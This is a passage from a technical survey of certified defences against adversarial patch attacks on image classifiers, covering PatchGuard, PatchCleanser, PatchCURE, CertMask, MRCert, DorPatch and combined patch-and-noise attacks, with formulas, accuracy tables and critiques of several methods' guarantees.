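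Larger receptive fields improve accuracy on clean images but let the patch affect more features. On ImageNette, fields of 33 × 33 pixels gave 96.3% clean and 86.0% certified accuracy, and fields of 9 × 9 gave 91.8% and 82.8%. CIFAR-10 images are so small that a small square cut from one may be unrecognisable even to a person. On that dataset, against 5 × 5 patches, PatchGuard certified 57.7% of images when it used column strips and 47.3% when it used BagNet-17.

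PatchGuard is also fast. With BagNet-17, it took 16.6 milliseconds per ImageNet image, compared with 11.8 for ResNet-50 and 387.9 for a network that classifies every column strip.

### Clipped BagNet and column smoothing in the same scheme

Xiang and colleagues show that two older defences are special cases of PatchGuard in which the masking step is switched off. Clipped BagNet, by Zhanyuan Zhang and colleagues, passes each local score u through the function

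tanh(0.05u − 1),

which keeps it between −1 and 1, and then adds up the results. A patch that controls k features can move the difference between two labels by at most 2k. With k = 36, the correct label therefore needs a lead of more than 72 points among the 640 features that the patch can't reach. Column smoothing goes further and replaces each score with a vote.

Both methods limit what a corrupted feature can contribute but leave that contribution in the total. Column smoothing's certificate also does not use the positions of the votes. Suppose eleven neighbouring strips vote C C W C C W C C W C C, where C is the correct label and W a wrong one, and a patch can change any three in a row. The correct label leads by 8 votes to 3, a lead of 5, but the standard rule requires 6. Yet any three neighbouring strips contain two correct votes and one wrong vote, so the attacker can change only two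 correct votes, and the correct label still wins by at least 6 to 5.

Robust masking can certify this case. Outside the patch's window, the wrong label has 2 votes and the correct label has 6. Removing another window takes at most 2 more votes from the correct label, which leaves it ahead by at least 4 to 2. In practice, adding robust masking to column strips raised certified accuracy by less than two points on both datasets in the table.

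### PatchCleanser: masking the pixels

PatchGuard can't use the best classifiers, because their receptive fields cover the whole image. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) removed this restriction by masking pixels before they reach the classifier. If a mask covers the whole patch, the classifier receives the same input as it would from the clean image under that mask, whatever its architecture. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so the method needs a set of masks in which at least one covers the patch completely, wherever the attacker puts it.

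Trying every position would take tens of thousands of masks. Making each mask larger than the patch reduces the number. For an image n pixels wide, a patch of at most p pixels and k masks per side, PatchCleanser uses

stride s = ⌈(n − p + 1)/k⌉ and mask width m = p + s − 1.

Neighbouring masks start s pixels apart. A patch that starts inside one mask but extends past its far edge must start at least s pixels into it, so the next mask covers the patch. With n = 224, p = 32 and k = 6, the stride is 33 pixels and each mask is 64 × 64 pixels. Thirty-six masks, each hiding about 8% of the picture, cover all 37,249 patch positions.

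#### Two rounds of masks

In the first round, PatchCleanser classifies the image under each of the 36 masks. If all the predicted labels match, it returns that label. They usually match on a clean photograph of a dog, because the dog is still recognisable with one square covered.

Suppose an attacker has added a patch to a picture of a dog that makes the classifier answer "cat". Most masks leave some of the patch visible and may still produce "cat", while a mask that covers the whole patch produces "dog". The defence can't simply trust the minority answer, because the attacker may have arranged for another mask to produce "fox".

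PatchCleanser resolves the disagreement with a second round of masking. It takes each mask whose label differs from the majority label, adds each of the 36 masks on top, and classifies the resulting images. If all of these labels match the label under the first mask alone, PatchCleanser returns that label. Otherwise, it moves on to the next mask whose label differs from the majority. If none of these masks passes the test, it returns the majority label.

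"Dog" passes this test because the patch is already masked, so adding another mask doesn't change the prediction. "Fox" fails because one of the added masks covers the patch and changes the prediction back to "dog".

#### The two-mask condition

The certificate requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. A pair may be the same mask twice, so the condition also covers single masks. If the condition holds, PatchCleanser returns the correct label for every patched version of the image. The proof is by cases, one for each way the defence can return an answer.

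If all the first-round predictions agree, their label is correct, because one of the masks covers the patch and gives the correct label. The second round rejects any wrong label that disagrees with the majority, because one of the added masks covers the patch and the classifier is correct on the clean image under that pair of masks.

If the majority label is wrong, the mask that covers the patch gives the correct label and is therefore among the dissenters. Every pair containing that mask also gives the correct label, so the second round returns that label before the defence can fall back on the majority.

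Checking the condition takes 666 predictions: 36 with single masks and 36 × 35/2 = 630 with pairs of different masks. The check needs the correct label, so it is used to measure performance on a test set. In use, the defence stops after the first 36 predictions if they agree, and otherwise needs up to 35 more for each mask whose prediction differs from the majority.

#### Results on ImageNet

With a vision transformer, PatchCleanser had 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 62.1% certified accuracy against patches covering 2% of the image. The same transformer without a defence had 84.8% clean accuracy, so PatchCleanser lowered it by less than one point. The 62.1% certified accuracy is higher than even PatchGuard's clean accuracy. With a ResNet, PatchCleanser had 81.6% clean accuracy and 53.0% certified accuracy.

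Certified accuracy fell to 46.1% for 64 × 64 patches and 20.5% for 112 × 112 patches, which cover a quarter of the image. A defender who overestimates the patch size loses some certified accuracy but almost no clean accuracy. Underestimating the size is worse, because a patch larger than the defender planned for may not fit under any mask.

Certified accuracy also depends on which patch shapes the defence must handle. In a test on 500 ImageNet pictures, Xiang and colleagues allowed any rectangle covering up to 1% of the image, from long thin lines to squares. Six mask shapes were enough to cover all these rectangles, but certified accuracy was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% when the patch had to be square.

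Using fewer masks saves time, but each mask is then larger and hides more of the object. The standard set of 36 masks took about 672 milliseconds per image. The fastest setting took 79 milliseconds and kept 82.7% clean accuracy, but certified accuracy dropped to 44.3%.

### Training networks to tolerate masks

These certificates depend on how well the network classifies an image with pieces missing, and training can improve that. For PatchGuard, Xiang and colleagues trained BagNet for 20 further rounds while hiding the window with the strongest evidence for the correct label, which imitates the worst case in the certificate. This raised certified accuracy from 13.3% to 26.0% on ImageNet, with clean accuracy almost unchanged, and from 31.7% to 47.3% on CIFAR-10.

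The gain was smaller on ImageNette, from 83.8% to 86.7%. The CIFAR-10 network already had 82.6% clean accuracy before this training, so a classifier can do well on clean images and still depend heavily on a few regions that a mask may hide.

Unlike adversarial training on patches, this mask-aware training does not require optimising an attack. The network learns to classify images with blank areas, and the proof covers whatever the patch contains. Training on patches of random pixels had done little for the robustness of Rao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, which still had to classify images with the adversarial patch visible.

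### Certified detection

Some defences are certified only to detect an attack. Minority Reports (McCoyd et al., 2020) masks the image at each possible position in turn and raises an alert if the resulting predictions differ. Its certificate guarantees that a patched image produces either the correct label or an alert.

Detection is much easier to certify than recovery. If the classifier labels the clean image correctly with each mask applied on its own, then the mask that covers the patch also gives the correct label on the patched image, so the predictions can't all agree on a wrong label. With PatchCleanser's mask set, this check takes 36 predictions, compared with 666 for recovery. In Xiang and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet, detection reached 74.3% certified accuracy, about 12 points more than recovery.

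The higher figure has two drawbacks. First, an attacker can make the system raise an alert every time, which is tolerable if a person can take over but not in a car without a driver. Second, the system raises false alarms on clean images. In the strictest version, a clean image gets a label only if all its masked predictions agree, which is the same condition the certificate uses, so clean accuracy is also 74.3%. Loosening the rule reduces false alarms but weakens the guarantee. At a clean accuracy of about 84%, detection certified roughly 60% of images, no better than PatchCleanser, which always returns a label.

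### Making masking faster

PatchCleanser is slow because it runs the whole classifier on every masked image. *PATCHCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) runs the early layers only once, applies the masks to the resulting features, and runs the later layers on each masked set. The early layers must have small receptive fields, or the patch would probably corrupt every feature before masking.

PatchCURE builds layers with small receptive fields from a vision transformer by restricting attention. In its early layers, tokens exchange information only within small groups, so a corrupted token can affect only its own group. The later layers use ordinary attention, which recovers some of the accuracy that local attention loses.

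The table gives ImageNet results for 32 × 32 patches. The first three PatchCURE versions divide the tokens into vertical strips 32 pixels wide, and the last uses blocks of 32 × 32 pixels.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ViT-B) | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
| PatchCURE, masks after layer 12 of 12 | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| PatchCURE, masks after layer 9 | 80.0% | 46.7% | 58.4 |
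| PatchCURE, masks after layer 6 | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 |
| PatchCURE, masks before layer 1, blocks | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2.0 |
| PatchCleanser | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 177.4 |
| Smoothed vision transformer | 73.2% | 38.2% | 0.8 |

PatchCleanser's figures are slightly lower here than in the original paper, which used a classifier trained on more data.

When PatchCURE applies its masks after the last layer, only an averaging step and a linear classifier have to run repeatedly, so it is almost as fast as the undefended network. It also certifies more images than the smoothed transformer and runs more than 200 times as fast. But for the highest certified accuracy, it has to mask the input itself, which makes it as slow as PatchCleanser.

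The share of features a mask has to remove helps explain the gap. By the formula for w, a 32-pixel patch can reach two of the seven strips, so a mask has to remove 2/7 of the features, or about 29%. With blocks, the patch can reach 2 × 2 of the 7 × 7, so the mask has to remove only about 8%. Moving the masks to an earlier layer doesn't change this, and certified accuracy with strips never rose above 47.8%.

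PatchCURE can also detect attacks without recovering the label. Its fastest detector certified 64.7% of ImageNet images at 196.8 images per second. Masking the input certified 74.3%, but at 2.5 images per second.

#### One round of masks

In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) try to avoid the second round of masking. Their masks cover every possible patch position at least k times. If every masked image gets the same label, the defence returns it. If the labels differ and some label has exactly k votes, the defence returns that label, on the assumption that the votes come from the k masks that hide the patch. Otherwise it returns the majority label. Lyu and colleagues report 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet against patches covering 2% of the image, 13.4 points more than PatchCleanser.

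The theorems in *CertMask* prove that the masks provide the required coverage, but not that the vote returns the correct label. Suppose that k masks hide the patch and give the correct label, and that one further mask happens to give it too. The correct label then has k + 1 votes. If the attacker makes all the remaining masks give the same wrong label, no label has exactly k votes, and the majority rule returns the wrong label.

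The problem is even plainer with k = 1, because the attacker only needs another label that appears once, and the rule can't tell which of the two is right. Yet the reported certified accuracy is highest at k = 1, reaching 78.6% for 3% patches. These figures appear to measure correct answers under every single mask, a condition that is enough for certified detection. The 75.5% is also close to the 74.3% that detection achieved with larger masks, so it shouldn't be read as a guarantee that the defence recovers the label.

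CertMask's saving in computation is also doubtful at the published settings. Its number of predictions grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's can grow with the square of that number, but CertMask uses many more masks. By Lyu and colleagues' formula, covering every 32-pixel patch six times with 48-pixel masks takes 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks. PatchCleanser needs at most 666 predictions, and often only 36.

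### Several labels in one picture

A multi-label classifier has to identify every kind of object in an image, such as the dog, bicycle and people in a street scene. PatchDEMUX, by Jacob and colleagues, treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question and applies PatchCleanser to each. A single run of the classifier on a masked image gives predictions for all the labels, so extra labels add little computation.

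Certifying each label separately is too pessimistic when there is only one patch. Suppose that only a patch in the bottom left corner could hide the dog and the bicycle from the classifier, and only a patch near the top could hide the people. None of the three labels can be certified separately, but the patch can't be in both places, so the classifier must still detect at least one of them. PatchDEMUX therefore counts the possible errors at each patch position and takes the largest count, instead of adding up the worst case for each label.

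On MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object, the undefended classifier had an average precision of 91.1. PatchDEMUX scored 85.3 on clean images, with a certified score of 44.9 against patches covering 2% of the image. Without the argument about positions, the certified score was 41.8. Many objects in the images are small, so a mask can easily hide one completely, and the classifier then cannot detect it.

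### Images that already contain a patch

The certified accuracies above come from clean test images with known labels. They estimate how often the defence will be right in use, but an operator can't use them to decide whether to trust the answer for a particular new image, which may already contain a patch and whose correct label is unknown.

An operator could replace the correct label in PatchCleanser's condition with the classifier's prediction for the unmasked image. *MRCert* shows that, if the clean image met the condition, this substitution never certifies an attacked version whose prediction has changed. The unmasked image gives the wrong label and the mask that hides the patch gives the correct one, so the predictions can't all agree. *MRCert* avoids this problem by treating clean and patched inputs differently.

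If all predictions under two masks match the unmasked label, the defence treats the image as clean and returns that label. It certifies the label if all predictions under three masks match as well. If any prediction under two masks differs from the unmasked label, the defence looks for a single mask whose label stays the same when any two more masks are added. That mask has probably removed the patch, so the defence returns its label, and certifies it if adding any three masks also leaves it unchanged.

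The extra masks are necessary because the proof has to cover a further patch in addition to one that may already be there. The guarantee assumes that every input is either clean or a clean image with one patch of limited size. On ImageNet with 16-pixel patches, MRCert had 35.1% certified accuracy on attacked images, while PatchCURE certified none. MRCert's figure is well below the usual ones for clean test images, even though the patch is smaller, because the network has to recognise objects under up to four masks. The method also needs many more predictions, since a set of 36 masks contains 630 pairs but 58,905 groups of four.

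### Why the certificates do not transfer to norm-bounded attacks

Every proof in this family relies on the attack leaving some part of the image completely unchanged. A norm-bounded attacker can change every pixel, so there may be no such part.

In PatchGuard, an attack on the whole image is equivalent to a patch 224 pixels wide. The formula gives a window of w = ⌈(224 + 17 − 1)/8⌉ = 30 features, but the feature map has only 26 along each side, so a window large enough to contain the damage would remove all the evidence. In PatchCleanser, a mask would have to hide the whole picture to cover the attack. With any smaller mask, the classifier still receives altered pixels, so its correct answers on the masked clean image don't guarantee correct answers on the masked attacked image. Voting fails as it does in column smoothing, because the attack can affect every vote.

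These defences are designed to stop a few large changes, but a norm-bounded attack makes many small ones. Suppose that the correct label scores 2 points and a wrong label 1 point at each of BagNet's 676 features. A faint pattern across the image could lower the correct label's score to 1.45 and raise the wrong label's to 1.55 at every feature. The wrong label then leads by 0.1 points everywhere, so no window stands out. After PatchGuard has removed 36 features for each label, the wrong label still leads by 64 points in total across the other 640.

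These certificates don't cover norm-bounded attacks, but such an attack may still fail. The network inside one of these defences could resist it for other reasons, such as adversarial training, though the masking and voting don't provide that resistance.

The certificates cover a faint change confined to a small enough block, because they allow the pixels there to take any value. The smallest central square in Ozbulak and colleagues' regional attacks covered about 17% of the image. That square would fit inside a 112 × 112 patch on a 224 × 224 image, so PatchCleanser's certificate for that patch size, which holds for 20.5% of ImageNet images, would cover it. The certificate would not apply if the same faint change were spread over the whole image.

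## Attacks outside the single-patch assumption and defences meant for both attackers

The proof behind a certificate against patches assumes that the attacker changes only one region, with a known maximum size and a shape the defender has planned for. A real attacker can also add a second sticker, or combine a sticker with a faint pattern over the rest of the image, and the certificate covers neither attack.

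### The assumptions behind a patch certificate

PatchCleanser's proof needs a mask that hides the whole attack, and breaking any of the assumptions can leave the defence without one.

Suppose the defender uses the standard 36 masks of 64 × 64 pixels, at least one of which will completely cover a 32-pixel patch wherever it is placed. A 40-pixel patch fits under one of these masks in about two-thirds of its possible positions. But the attacker can choose a position where every mask leaves part of the patch visible. The certificate then doesn't apply, although the attack may still fail.

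Whether a mask can cover a patch depends on the patch's shape as well as its area. A strip 2 pixels high and 224 pixels wide takes up less than 1% of the image, but a mask 64 pixels wide can't cover it. Xiang and colleagues add masks of other shapes to handle such patches. For example, a rectangle that takes up at most 1% of the image and is between 6 and 12 pixels high can't be more than 83 pixels wide, so a 12 × 83 mask can cover any rectangle of this kind.

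The assumption that pixels outside the patch are untouched is the strictest. If the attacker slightly changes a single pixel far from the patch, masking the patch no longer gives the same image as masking the clean photograph. A real sticker could also change pixels outside the patch, for instance by casting a shadow. Ordinary camera noise doesn't invalidate the proof, because the "clean image" can be the noisy photograph that the camera would have taken without the sticker. Noise may still reduce the number of images that can be certified.

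A norm certificate also depends on a limit that the defender can't enforce, and its proof doesn't cover changes larger than ε. Xiang and colleagues point out that defences against norm-bounded attacks must assume a norm and a budget, much as theirs assumes a patch size. But a norm limits only the overall size of the change. Cutting a patch into four pieces and moving them apart can leave the L_2 size of the change the same, so an L_2 certificate with a large enough radius would cover both versions, while a patch certificate may cover the single block but not the four pieces.

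### Certificates for two patches

To defend against two patches, PatchCleanser can treat every pair of masks as a single mask. Its two-round proof then requires correct predictions under every combination of up to four masks. *DorPatch* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2024) puts this at about 198,000 predictions per image. Many of these repeat the same masks paired differently, so only about 67,000 masked images are distinct, which is still 100 times as many as for one patch.

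Xiang and colleagues certified 45.8% of 500 ImageNet pictures against two squares that each covered 1% of the image, compared with 63.2% against one square covering 2%. The attacker controls the same number of pixels in both cases, but the network has to recognise the object with more separate areas hidden.

*MRCert* gives further figures for two patches, because its strictest condition for images that may already be patched is the same four-mask condition. On ImageNet, 38.7% of images met this condition for 16-pixel patches and 15.6% for 32-pixel patches. PatchCURE, the faster masking defence, could not certify any image against two patches of 48 × 48 pixels or larger.

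Certified detection is less affected by a second patch. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, propose HiCert, which raises an alert if a masked prediction differs from the unmasked one or has low confidence. It certifies a clean image if every masked prediction is either correct or wrong with low confidence. If a patch then causes a wrong answer, the prediction with the patch masked either differs from that answer or has low confidence, so HiCert raises an alert.

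When the patches covered 1% of the image in total, HiCert's certified accuracy on ImageNet was 82.0% against one square patch and 80.2% against two. But the share of correctly classified clean images that set off an alert rose from 47.1% to 61.2%, so an operator defending against two patches would have to review most of them.

### Patches spread over an object

In the DorPatch attack, He and colleagues spread many small pieces over the image and optimised them together so that the pattern would still work when part of it was hidden. The attacker knew the classifier's weights but nothing about the defence.

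The table shows ImageNet results with PatchCleanser set up for patches covering up to 3% of the image. The last column gives the share of attacked images that received a wrong label and still passed PatchCleanser's certification check.

| Attack | Share of image changed | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy with PatchCleanser | Wrong label passed the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaVAN, one square | 3% | 6.2% | 89.1% | 0% |
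| Eykholt and colleagues' stickers | 3% | 0% | 56.4% | 0.8% |
| DorPatch | 3% | 4.4% | 10.2% | 49.8% |
| LaVAN, one square | 12% | 0% | 76.2% | 0% |
| Eykholt and colleagues' stickers | 12% | 0% | 16.7% | 5.5% |
| DorPatch | 12% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 87.1% |

The 12% LaVAN square is four times the area that PatchCleanser was set up for, yet the defence still classified most of the images correctly. No proof guarantees this result, and an attacker who designed the square with PatchCleanser in mind might do better.

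Spreading the changes out explains only part of DorPatch's success. Eykholt and colleagues' stickers also come in several pieces, but covering some of them often disables the attack. When He and colleagues stopped optimising DorPatch to survive partial covering, accuracy with PatchCleanser recovered to at least 86.7%, and no wrong label passed the check. Letting PatchCleanser use two masks at a time helped little against the full attack, raising accuracy from 10.2% to 16.3% when DorPatch changed 3% of the image.

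The attack also worked when printed. He et al. printed two photographs of street signs, stuck the pieces of the attack onto them and filmed the results under different lighting and from different angles. PatchCleanser's accuracy was at most 2.4%. Preparing the attack took about 30 minutes, compared with five minutes for a single patch. The targets were flat prints on a wall, which are easier to attack than signs on a road.

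An attacker without the classifier's weights would do worse. In one test with 6% of the image changed, 45.3% of the attacks transferred to another network. For this reason, He and colleagues recommend keeping the model secret until better defences exist, although many attacks would still succeed.

They conclude that attackers can evade every certified defence that assumes the patch is confined to one area. PatchCleanser was the only certified defence they tested, but the argument is plausible for the others too, since pieces spread across an image can reach most strips or receptive fields. A certificate against sparse attacks would cover scattered pieces, but existing certificates cover far too few pixels. Changing 3% of a 224 × 224 image means changing about 1,500 pixels, while Levine and Feizi's median sparse certificate on ImageNet covered 16.

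### Wrong answers that pass the certification check

PatchCleanser's theorem covers a clean image and every version of it with one patch of limited size. DorPatch's images are outside that set, so they do not disprove the theorem. To break the guarantee, an attacker would need a single patch of an allowed size and shape that changed the answer on an image meeting the two-mask condition. This would point to an error in the proof or the program. The flaw in Lyu and colleagues' voting rule is of this kind, because the rule can return a wrong label even when the attack stays within the threat model.

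The certified wrong labels in the table have a different cause. He and colleagues ran PatchCleanser's check with the predicted label in place of the correct one. For an attacked image labelled "cat", passing this check means that adding one more patch would not change the answer from "cat". That may well be true even when "cat" is the wrong label.

*MRCert* shows that a wrong label can't pass this check within the threat model if the clean image was certified. Consistent with this, He and colleagues found that no LaVAN image with a wrong label passed the check. A certified wrong label therefore means that either the clean image couldn't be certified or the attack broke one of the assumptions. The defender can't tell from the image alone that this has happened.

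### Filtered-ViT

*Filtered-ViT* (2025) is designed to defend against several patches at once. It puts a filter in front of a smoothed vision transformer like Salman and colleagues'. The filter replaces each pixel with a weighted median of its surroundings, which reduces the influence of isolated extreme values. It uses windows of three sizes and gives most weight to the size that best fits the local image.

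On ImageNet, Filtered-ViT's reported robust accuracy was 53.2% with one LaVAN patch covering 1% of the image and 46.3% with four patches. Without the filter, the smoothed transformer's robust accuracy fell from 43.8% to 31.2%. The filter made less difference when a single patch covered 4% of the image: robust accuracy was 36.7% with the filter and 35.3% without it.

These are measured results, although the formula behind them borrows the vote margin from certified smoothing. That margin depends on how many partial views one patch can reach in an unfiltered image. Filtered-ViT's largest window is 7 × 7 pixels, so the filter can spread a patch's influence three pixels beyond its edge. The filter can also use an attention map that depends on the whole image. The paper has no theorem that accounts for these effects or for several patches, and it reports no attack designed to get past the filter.

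The test also placed the patches only in the corners, which favours column smoothing. Suppose the strips are 19 pixels wide and wrap round the sides of the image, and each patch is 22 pixels wide. The top and bottom patches on each side share columns, and the wrapping makes the left and right patches adjacent, so all four touch only 62 of the 224 strips. Four patches in well-separated columns would touch 160. Certifying the correct label would then require a lead of about 320 votes, which is more than the total number of votes.

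### Training on several attack types

No certificate described so far covers both a sticker and a faint change to the whole image. Adversarial training has no such restriction in principle, because the defender can include several kinds of attack. In 2019, Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh compared two ways of doing this. Let L_i be the highest loss that attack i finds on a training image. The defender can train on the worst attack, by minimising

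E[ max(L₁, …, L_k) ],

or on the average, by minimising

E[ (L₁ + … + L_k) / k ].

Training on the worst attack focuses on the network's current weakness, while training on the average also includes attacks the network already resists. Both methods run every attack on every batch, so computation grows with the number of attacks.

Tramèr and Boneh found that networks trained on several attacks were less robust to each one than networks trained on that attack alone. They also proved, for a simple statistical model of the data, that robustness to L_∞ changes can conflict with robustness to L_1 changes. Their experiments covered attacks bounded in different norms, as well as rotations and shifts, but not patches.

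Later work has looked for ways to cover many norms with fewer attacks. *Deep Adversarial Defense Against Multilevel-Lp Attacks* (2024) searches for networks that resist both L_1 and L_∞ attacks and combines several of them to resist the norms in between. A linear classifier shows why two norms might be enough. If it gives the correct label for every change in the L_1 set and every change in the L_∞ set, it also does so for any weighted average of two such changes. These averages include every change with an L_2 size of up to

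√(ε₁ · ε_∞),

where ε₁ and ε_∞ are the two budgets. With budgets of 12 and 8/255, this is about 0.61, which is more than RobustBench's L_2 budget of 0.5. Real networks aren't linear, so they may not get this extra protection.

An L_1 budget of 12 does not cover patches in the same way, because it allows only 12 values, or four colour pixels, to change all the way from 0 to 1. A defender who wants protection against patches has to add them as a separate attack. *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) used one training method against both universal L_∞ changes and patches, but in separate experiments, so it doesn't show whether a single network can learn to resist both.

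DorPatch gives some evidence on attacks between the two extremes. When it changed 3% of a CIFAR-10 image, an ordinary network had 0.6% accuracy, and a network with the same architecture trained on L_∞ attacks had 57.3%. Wu and colleagues' rectangle training, tested on a different architecture, raised accuracy from 2.3% to 29.6%. Norm-bounded training may have helped more here than it did against eyeglass frames because DorPatch also limits the L_2 size of its changes to make them less visible. When DorPatch changed 12% of the image, accuracy fell to 13.0% for the L_∞-trained network and 0.9% for the rectangle-trained one.

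### Benchmarks with unfamiliar attacks

Benchmarks that test defences against attacks not seen in training seem to rarely include patches. Daniel Kang and colleagues introduced one such benchmark in 2019, with attacks such as simulated fog, snow and elastic distortion. CARBEN, a benchmark cited in *Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (2024), combines norm-bounded changes with changes in properties such as colour, brightness and rotation. Neither includes adversarial patches, while ImageNet-Patch, from Pintor and colleagues, contains only patches. A defender who wants to compare models against both attackers therefore has to combine results from separate tests.

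### A patch together with faint noise

A network that passes both kinds of test may still fail when one attacker combines the two methods. Suppose the correct label leads by 5 points, and a faint pattern can reduce that lead by 3 and a patch by 4. Neither changes the answer alone, but if their effects add up, together they reduce the lead by 7 and the answer changes.

The combined attacker may choose any valid image of the form

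(1 − m) ⊙ (x + δ) + m ⊙ x'', with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε.

Here m is the mask that marks the patch's position, x'' supplies the pixels inside the patch, and δ is the faint change to the rest of the image. Training on the worst or the average of two separate attacks doesn't necessarily prepare a network for this larger set.

*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) tests a related combination, with random noise instead of noise chosen by an attacker. It adds three kinds of noise to images containing Pintor and colleagues' ready-made patches. The table gives the results for impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values, on three of the ten networks tested.

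| Network | Clean accuracy | With patch | With patch and Gaussian noise | With patch and impulse noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 46.5% | 6.9% | 2.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 82.7% | 60.9% | 19.7% | 12.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.1% | 82.7% | 68.2% | 62.8% |

The study doesn't report accuracy with noise alone, so the noise itself may have caused some of these losses. The attack success rates are more informative. On ResNet-50, the rate rose from 7.0% with the patch alone to 27.7% with added Gaussian noise and 30.3% with added impulse noise. These rates are far below the error rates, so they appear to count only images classified as the patch's target label. Noise alone would seldom produce that label, so the increase suggests that noise made the patches more effective.

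An attacker who optimised the noise and the patch together could probably do more damage with much fainter noise. Published measurements of that attack are hard to find, as are certificates against it.

### A norm-robust classifier inside a masking scheme

One way to certify a model against the combined attack would be to run PatchCleanser with a classifier that already has norm certificates. The existing proof needs little change. Treat the faintly altered picture x + δ as the clean image, to which the attacker then adds a patch. PatchCleanser returns the correct label if the classifier is correct on x + δ under every pair of masks. The defender doesn't know δ, so the condition has to hold for every allowed change:

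f((x + δ) ⊙ m₀ ⊙ m₁) = y for all masks m₀ and m₁ and every δ with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε.

In this formula, a mask is 0 where it hides the image and 1 elsewhere. Hiding pixels can't increase the norm of δ, so a norm certificate with radius ε for each masked image is enough. With the standard 36 masks, each picture needs 666 norm certificates instead of 666 ordinary predictions.

With Cohen and colleagues' Gaussian smoothing, which uses 100,000 noisy copies per certificate, this would take about 67 million network runs per picture. To keep the total chance of a false certificate below 0.1%, the defender would have to limit each certificate's chance of being false to about 0.00015%.

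A Lipschitz-bounded network would take only one run for each masked image, but all 666 results would need a large enough margin. Hu and colleagues' network certified fewer than half of unmasked ImageNet images even at a small L_2 radius. The share certified under every pair of masks would probably be much lower, especially if the network hadn't trained on masked images.

Column smoothing could be adapted in a similar way. The defender would count only strips whose correct votes have norm certificates, and assume that the attacker can change all the others. If c of n strips have such votes and a patch can touch k strips, the correct label is guaranteed to win when

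2c > n + 2k.

For a 5 × 5 patch on CIFAR-10, with 32 strips of width 4, this requires certified correct votes from at least 25 strips. The network would have to recognise most objects from a narrow strip and also resist a faint attack on that strip.

It is unclear whether anyone has built and certified either system. Zhang and colleagues' detector uses a similar combination. It blurs strong patterns and then passes the image to a network trained on L_∞ attacks, but it has been tested only against attacks, not certified.
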